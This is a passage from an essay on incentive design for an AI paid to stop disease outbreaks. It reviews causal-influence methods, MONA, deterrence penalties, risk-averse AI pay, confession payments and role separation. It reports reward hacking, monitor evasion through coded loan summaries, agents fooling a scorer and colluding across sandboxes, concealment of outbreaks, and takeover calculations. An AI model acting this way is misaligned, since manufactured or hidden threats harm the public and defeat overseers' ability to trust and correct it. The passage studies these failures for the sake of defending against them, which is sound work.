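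The definition measures real harm, so it doesn't help an overseer who can't see the harm. An AI that conceals an outbreak would look harmless, and a feigned outbreak would count as harmful only if the overseer learned about the needless quarantine. Calculating harm also requires a causal model of what would otherwise have happened to the same people, the same difficulty that made the AI's responsibility hard to prove.

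### Cutting the path from the outbreak to the bonus

All these designs change what the overseer rewards. Another approach is to train the AI as if it couldn't influence whether outbreaks start. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find the influence that has to be removed. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, which has nodes for the agent's decision, its reward and other facts about the world, with arrows from causes to effects.

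In one of their examples, an AI chooses posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. An arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from the opinions to the clicks. The AI could therefore get more clicks by polarising the user, who would then click more predictably.

The diagram for the outbreak AI contains a similar chain:

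$$\text{instructions to the laboratory} \to \text{outbreak} \to \text{rescue} \to \text{bonus}.$$

A separate arrow runs from the AI's containment work to the rescue, and people want the AI to use that one. The AI has an *instrumental control incentive* on the outbreak if controlling the outbreak separately would change how much it could earn. In symbols, let $U$ be the total reward and $o$ what the agent observes. The agent has this incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is an action $a$ with

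$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,],$$

where $U_{X_a}$ is the reward if $X$ took the value it would have had after action $a$ and everything else followed $\pi^*$. With a single decision, the diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the reward. An overseer can check this without knowing any of the probabilities.

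*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to train agents without an incentive to influence *delicate* parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. The method calculates the agent's reward in training as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

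They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the training procedure calculates rewards as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains the agent nothing and it goes the long way. The agent can still respond to what has happened, so if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

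In the three-state model, the start of an outbreak would be the delicate part and waiting would be the default. Whatever the AI does in Quiet, the training procedure gives it the reward it would expect if threats arose at the natural rate. Provoking and waiting are therefore both worth about 0.96, and even slight effort or risk in provoking would make waiting better. The AI still earns 1 for stopping a real outbreak.

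Removing the incentive to start outbreaks also removes the incentive to prevent them. The AI no longer gains by keeping silent about the six cases of pneumonia, but it has no reason to make the telephone call either, because its reward is calculated as if the outbreak were beyond its control. The overseer would have to reward prevention separately. The overseer also can't treat everything about the outbreak as delicate, because the AI would then have no reason to contain it. How an outbreak starts has to be treated as delicate, but not how it ends. If the bonus grows with the size of the outbreak, and size is not treated as delicate, the AI can still earn a larger bonus by letting a known outbreak grow.

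False reports affect the AI's reward by a different path, because they change the record that determines the reward. An overseer could treat the record as delicate too, and reward the AI according to what the record would have shown without its interference. That would remove the gain from faking or hiding threats, but the overseer would need sensors or inspectors that the AI doesn't control.

An AI with no incentive to cause an outbreak can still cause one by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other reasons rarely damage it. A laboratory full of pathogens doesn't seem very stable. They tested their method in a simulation in which people become more interested in whatever topics an AI recommends. Removing the incentive to change people's interests slowed the change, with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop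 it, because even random recommendations changed people's interests somewhat.

The method also depends on a good estimate of the natural course of events. For effects that take more than one step, the designer generally can't get this estimate from experiments alone and needs a simulator or further assumptions. The analysis covers only what the best policy for the given reward would gain. Ward and colleagues explain that a control incentive is a property of optimal policies, whereas an intention concerns a particular agent's reasons for its policy. An AI that learned to create threats somewhere else could keep doing so even after the overseer had cut every arrow in the diagram.

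### Judging each step before its outcome is known

A provoked threat pays only because training gives the first step credit for a bonus that arrives later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose withholding that credit. The name stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. MONA adjusts each action using only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

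Suppose that the outbreak AI sends a laboratory bad instructions. It earns no bonus that week, and next week's bonus doesn't affect how training treats the instructions. If the overseer notices that the instructions are bad, they get low approval. If the overseer can't tell, they get the same approval as good instructions, so the AI still has no reason to prefer them. MONA's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to detect the scheme. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that when a MONA agent acts, it has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but on nothing later.

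The same reasoning applies to neglect. The AI gets no credit for the larger bonus that staying silent would bring in April, but it earns approval for a call in March if it explains why the call matters.

#### Easy tests and coded loan reports

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, not on whether they were demanding. This setting is probably the closest of the three to a manufactured threat, because the model sets the problem it is later rewarded for solving. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned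 the list unchanged. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

In another setting, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher than that while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

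The last setting was a smaller version of Armstrong's grid world, in which a robot can block a camera and push extra boxes into a hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data the researchers released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated 91.5% of the time, and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. For MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also worked on an agent that always cheated at the start of training, which is encouraging for an overseer worried about habits learned earlier.

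These results depended on how the researchers produced the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, they let a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used its score as the approval, and the coded summaries reappeared. An overseer who approved instructions to laboratories by checking how well the resulting outbreaks went would make the same mistake. Approval has to come from a prediction, and better forecasters don't fully solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so approve the cheat.

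#### What MONA costs and what it leaves

An AI trained this way can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. An AI working on outbreaks might similarly miss a containment method that no epidemiologist would have approved in advance. But if approval is based on an accurate forecast of how well an expert would do by taking over at each point, MONA does at least as well as the expert and can do better.

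Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Eighteen months later, in the Hugging Face incident, agents spent days preparing to fool a scorer. Such agents look more like the systems MONA was meant for.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. An AI paid for each week without an incident can record the pneumonia cases as winter flu and collect that week's pay at once. A false report of a new outbreak may also earn immediate approval, since it looks like useful work. If the steps are too long, the AI can even create a real threat and stop it within one step. For example, an AI rewarded once a month could start an outbreak on the 3rd and stop it by the 20th. The overseer needs steps short enough that nothing very dangerous can happen within one, and for a highly capable AI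 they may have to be very short.

MONA also removes only the encouragement that its own training would give. A model may have learned from other training to care about later rewards, and could then plan far ahead. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent might also stumble on the first step of a cheat, though they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for cheats.

Most of these experiments used approval that the researchers had designed to fit the task. In the camera world, the approval came from an exact calculation of the intended behaviour. Heath replaced that calculation with simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, which are closer to what a real overseer would have. The best run never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training was short, at most 3,072 steps against about a million in the original,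 and most results come from a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the method works with a less reliable overseer.

Heath suggests several more realistic tests, including one with software that detects intrusions into a computer network. Such a system can score well by narrowing what counts as an alert. Each adjustment is defensible because it reduces false alarms, but together they make the system miss new kinds of attack. This is a gradual version of a concealed catastrophe, and MONA might prevent it if the reward for few alerts came only after many adjustments. The overseer would still have to judge each adjustment without knowing which future attacks it would hide.

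## Penalties, limits on reward and separation of roles

Most designs that make a manufactured threat unprofitable need a forecast of what would have happened without the AI. Without a good forecast, the overseer can only set an inexact reward, and some schemes remain profitable. The overseer can still make these schemes too risky to be worthwhile, or divide the work so that no single AI can carry them out.

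### How large a penalty has to be

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) treated crime as an ordinary choice in which people weigh the gain against the chance and size of the punishment. This describes an AI that maximises its reward better than it describes most criminals.

Suppose a manufactured rescue pays the AI $R$ if the overseer never finds out and costs it $P$ if the overseer does, which happens with probability $d$. The expected gain is $(1-d)R - dP$, so the scheme loses on average when

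$$\frac{P}{R} > \frac{1-d}{d}.$$

The penalty has to exceed the bonus if the overseer catches half of all schemes, 19 times the bonus if it catches 5%, and 99 times the bonus if it catches 1%. Manufactured threats are hard to trace, so the overseer will probably catch only a small share of them.

The formula seems to offer a bargain, which is to inspect rarely and fine enormously. But inspectors make mistakes. Let $f$ be the chance that the overseer wrongly blames the AI for an outbreak that it honestly stopped. An honest rescue then earns $(1-f)R - fP$ on average, and if that is negative, an AI that cares only about its reward will leave natural outbreaks alone. The penalty therefore has to satisfy

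$$\frac{1-d}{d} < \frac{P}{R} < \frac{1-f}{f}.$$

If the overseer blames a guilty AI 5% of the time ($d$) and an innocent one 1% of the time ($f$), any penalty between 19 and 99 times the bonus works. If $f$ rises to 4%, the range shrinks to between 19 and 24 times the bonus. No penalty works if the overseer blames innocent AIs as often as guilty ones.

An AI with its own goals also has a limited amount to lose. The overseer can ordinarily do no worse than stop its pay and retrain it or shut it down, so an AI that already expects the agency to replace it next month has almost nothing to lose. Forethought thinks future AIs may well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and if so, inventing harsher punishments could be wrong.

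Since the penalty $P$ has a ceiling, the overseer has to keep the bonus $R$ small. If everything the AI could lose is worth 100 to it, the scheme becomes worthwhile for the AI when the bonus is above about 5.3 at a detection rate of 5%, or above about 1 at a detection rate of 1%.

A steady wage gives the AI more to lose without making outbreaks more attractive. Suppose the agency pays $w$ every week whatever happens, and stops for good if it catches the AI cheating. With the three-state model's discount factor of 0.99, the future wages are worth $99w$ today. At a detection rate of 5%, they deter the AI if $99w$ is more than $19R$, so the weekly wage has to be about a fifth of the bonus $R$. At 1%, it has to be more than the whole bonus. Deterring a less patient AI is much more expensive. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future wages are worth only $9w$, so even at a 5% detection rate the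 weekly wage has to be more than two bonuses.

The overseer can also cap the AI's total reward. If the AI in the three-state model can earn at most one bonus a year, provoking threats is worth about 2.4 instead of 33 (ignoring natural threats, but counting the 1% chance that a rescue fails and ends the AI's income). The AI still profits from starting an outbreak, but only one a year instead of one every two weeks. Once it has earned that year's bonus, it gets nothing for stopping a natural outbreak later in the year.

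### AIs that prefer small, sure payments

A cap limits what the overseer pays out. Forethought proposes limiting what the AI wants, by training it to be *risk-averse* about money and other resources, so that each extra dollar matters less to it than the one before. The paper recommends aiming for the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future pay, and $\alpha$ sets how cautious it is. With $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and the entire universe is worth 1. The AI needn't value money for its own sake. It might want money to make paperclips.

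The paper's main concern is rebellion. Suppose an AI gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $x$ for cooperating. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe, even if it were certain of getting paid. The risk-averse AI cooperates if $0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x})$ is more than 0.5, which requires a payment of about $394. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, this equals a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. Forethought suggests paying each running copy separately, since copies may not care about one another's money. At that wage, a thousand outbreak AIs would cost about $100 a day. The paper recommends paying far more than the minimum to leave a margin for error.

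The same function gives a striking answer for manufactured threats. Say that an honest AI can count on pay worth $S$, that it loses all of it if the overseer catches it, and that an undetected scheme adds a bonus $R$. The AI stays honest if

$$1 - e^{-\alpha S} > (1-d)\left(1 - e^{-\alpha(S+R)}\right).$$

This holds for every $R$ once $S$ is at least $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{d}$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that is about $300 at a detection rate of 5% and $461 at 1%. For an AI that valued every dollar equally, $S$ would have to be 19 or 99 times the bonus, respectively. The AI doesn't have to trust the overseer very much. An AI deciding whether to rebel compares a promised payment with something it could seize for itself, but an AI deciding whether to manufacture a threat depends on the same overseer for both the wage and the bonus, so doubts about payment count equally against both.

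The AI must believe that honesty is safer than dishonesty. If it thinks the overseer is more likely to blame an innocent AI than to catch a guilty one, no wage is high enough to keep it honest.

#### Too much caution

Forethought warns against making AIs too risk-averse, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. In the outbreak AI's job, caution is more likely to lead to concealment. Suppose the AI expects $300 of future pay, which has a utility of 0.95 on a scale where no amount of money reaches 1, and it finds an outbreak that it didn't cause. If it reports the outbreak, there is a 10% chance that the agency wrongly blames it and cuts off its pay. If it files the cases as winter flu, that chance is 2%. Hiding the outbreak has an expected utility of $0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 0.93$, while reporting it can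 never be worth more than 0.90, whatever bonus the agency adds for honesty. An AI that valued every dollar equally would report the outbreak for an extra $27. An agency that hires risk-averse AIs should therefore make it a higher priority to avoid punishing honest reports than to increase the reward for them.

Risk-averse AIs also care a great deal about avoiding outcomes that are catastrophic by the standard of their own goals. Forethought considers whether one might seize power to prevent such an outcome. In its example, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that a successful takeover would prevent. A takeover attempt succeeds half the time, so attempting one leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the AI cooperates instead, the chance stays at 20%, but in 51% of those cases the AI is paid and can use the money to make the outcome slightly better. That leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe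 that the AI can't soften. The AI cooperates because it cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it.

Forethought is less confident that such an AI would obey instructions that raise the risk of catastrophe. If the AI is 90% sure that it could still receive and spend its pay during a catastrophe, it will accept an instruction that multiplies the risk by about ten. But when the risk is already tiny, an ordinary instruction might multiply it by a thousand. This is a drawback for an AI that guards against rare disasters, because it might refuse to switch off a city's sensors for an afternoon of maintenance.

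#### Whether training could produce such an AI

Forethought suggests offering AIs real gambles for small prizes during training and rewarding them for choosing cautiously. In its early experiments on language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous stakes. A bonus for stopping an outbreak is much closer to the training gambles than control of the world is, so the caution would not have to generalize as far. However, Forethought raises the concern that an AI might be cautious when it knows the odds, as in roulette, but reckless when it has to estimate them. An AI paid to stop outbreaks would have to estimate its chance of getting away with a scheme.

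Another of the paper's methods is to leave the ordinary training reward unchanged and pay the AI real money according to how much reward it earns. Forethought sizes the payments so that the policy with the most expected reward also gives the AI the most expected utility. This is convenient for a developer, but any mistake in the reward carries over to the payments. If the reward is a rescue bonus, provoking outbreaks still ranks first, and the AI learns from the payments that provoking them is worth the risk. Risk aversion might discourage a scheme that training has not already rewarded, but producing it this way wouldn't fix a bad reward.

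### Paying for confessions

If small payments can persuade AIs to cooperate, they might also persuade them to share what they know. Forethought proposes paying AIs to reveal that they are *misaligned*, meaning they have goals their developers didn't intend, so that people can study them and take precautions. An AI might also know that it or another copy of it started an outbreak, when investigators would need months to find out.

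Such payments reward an AI for having something to confess, just as paying people to confess to tax fraud would give them a reason to commit it. To see this using the terms of the deterrence condition, let $C$ be the payment for confessing to a manufactured outbreak, and suppose that an AI that confesses gives up the bonus but escapes the penalty. Silence is worth $(1-d)R - dP$, so the AI confesses only if $C$ is more than that. But if $C$ is above zero, an AI can profit by starting an outbreak just to confess to it.

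Both requirements can hold only if staying silent has a negative value for the AI, which is the same as the deterrence condition. If that condition holds, a pardon with no payment is enough to get a confession from an AI that started an outbreak out of habit or by misjudging its chances. Otherwise, any payment large enough to produce a confession makes outbreaks profitable. The overseer would also have to limit the pardon to confessions made before an investigation begins, or the AI could wait to see whether anyone suspected it before confessing.

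Paying one AI to inform on another has a similar weakness when the two share their earnings, because they could take turns starting outbreaks and reporting them. A reward for each danger found is worse if the finder can also create dangers. An AI that writes a network's software and is paid for every security hole it reports has an incentive to add holes, just as people in Hanoi bred rats to collect a bounty.

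Hidden goals are different, because an AI doesn't usually choose its goals to earn a payment, though it might still claim a goal it doesn't have. The best reply to the objection is to pay the AI first, unconditionally. The developer gives it a modest sum and, subject to some vetting, lets it buy whatever it likes. If it orders paperclips, that reveals something about what it wants. An AI without a hidden goal gets the same amount, so having one earns nothing extra.

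This addresses the perverse incentive well, but an AI that expects to be retrained if its purchases reveal its goal can hide that goal by buying something respectable instead. Forethought proposes offering enough that the AI would rather pursue its goal a little now than keep hiding it. How the AI spends the money also doesn't show who caused a particular incident, such as who sent a laboratory bad instructions.

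The AI also has to believe that the money is real. Forethought acknowledges that developers control almost everything an AI sees, and that both developers and users will probably make many fake offers. Its main suggestion is to start actually paying AIs, both in training and in deployment, and to build a record that a capable AI could check against other evidence. Small payments help because an AI is more likely to believe a promise that would cost little to keep.

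### Dividing the work

To profit from a manufactured rescue, an AI has to start a threat, get credit for removing it, and hide its own role. A health agency could make this harder by having one AI look for outbreaks, another contain them, and an independent laboratory investigate where each one came from.

The finder, the container and the investigator should earn nothing per event. If the agency pays the finder for each outbreak, it will get false alarms, and if it pays the container for each rescue, it gives the container a reason to cause outbreaks. An investigator has a reason to accuse AIs if it earns a fee for each one it finds guilty, and to acquit them if its contract depends on the agency's good reputation.

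With flat pay, however, a lazy finder earns as much as a careful one. The agency could instead plant invented patient records in the data and base the finder's pay on how many it flags, with a deduction for flagging healthy controls. A finder that started a real outbreak or hid one would gain nothing, because only the planted cases count towards its pay. The agency could similarly score the container on simulated outbreaks. But an AI might learn to recognise the planted cases and work hard only on those.

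Dividing the work also delays the response. If cases double every week and whoever finds the outbreak needs a week to convince whoever must contain it, the outbreak will be twice as large before anyone acts.

The larger problem is that AI systems may collude or share the same faults. Suppose each of the three parties would go along with a given scheme 5% of the time. If they decide independently, all three go along with it in one case out of 8,000. If they are copies that always decide alike, all three do so in one case out of 20. If they decide alike a tenth of the time and independently otherwise, all three do so in about one case out of 200, about 40 times as often as if they always decided independently.

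In the Hugging Face incident, agents in separate sandboxes found a way to communicate and work together, so sandboxing AIs separately isn't enough. Using systems from different developers should help, though they may still misread the same laboratory samples if they were trained on much the same data.

Risk aversion would make bribery harder. In Forethought's example, an AI that is 51% sure of getting $394 from its employer would turn down an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it were at most 50% sure that the outsider would pay. A container would therefore struggle to bribe an investigator that thought the agency was more likely to pay. But if the two shared a fault, the investigator might help the container without a bribe. For example, it might clear a staged outbreak because, like the container, it sees no harm in a small one.

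One of the roles could go to a person, even one who couldn't stop the catastrophe alone. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that at each step either acts or lets an advisor decide. It acts by itself only if the advisor might have done the same under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. The paper assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has at least a small chance of taking the best one, and proves that a sufficiently patient agent then does almost as well as possible. These assumptions are too strong when a catastrophe is near, because any delay risks a permanent loss. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* therefore requires the advisor to be this reliable only once the danger is over, and allows it to lose some value before then. It proves that, in certain limiting cases, the agent averts the catastrophe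 with probability close to 1 while the advisor alone would fail with probability close to 1. *New paper* (2019), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that under certain assumptions the agent's reward and advice are also safe from tampering. The proofs cover a finite list of possible environments that includes the real one, and they measure success by the stated reward. If that reward includes a bonus for rescues, the best action in a quiet week is to start an outbreak. A decent advisor would never do that, so *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*'s assumption that the advisor sometimes takes the best action fails, and its guarantee no longer applies. The agent still wouldn't start an outbreak by itself, as long as it considered it plausible that the advisor never would.
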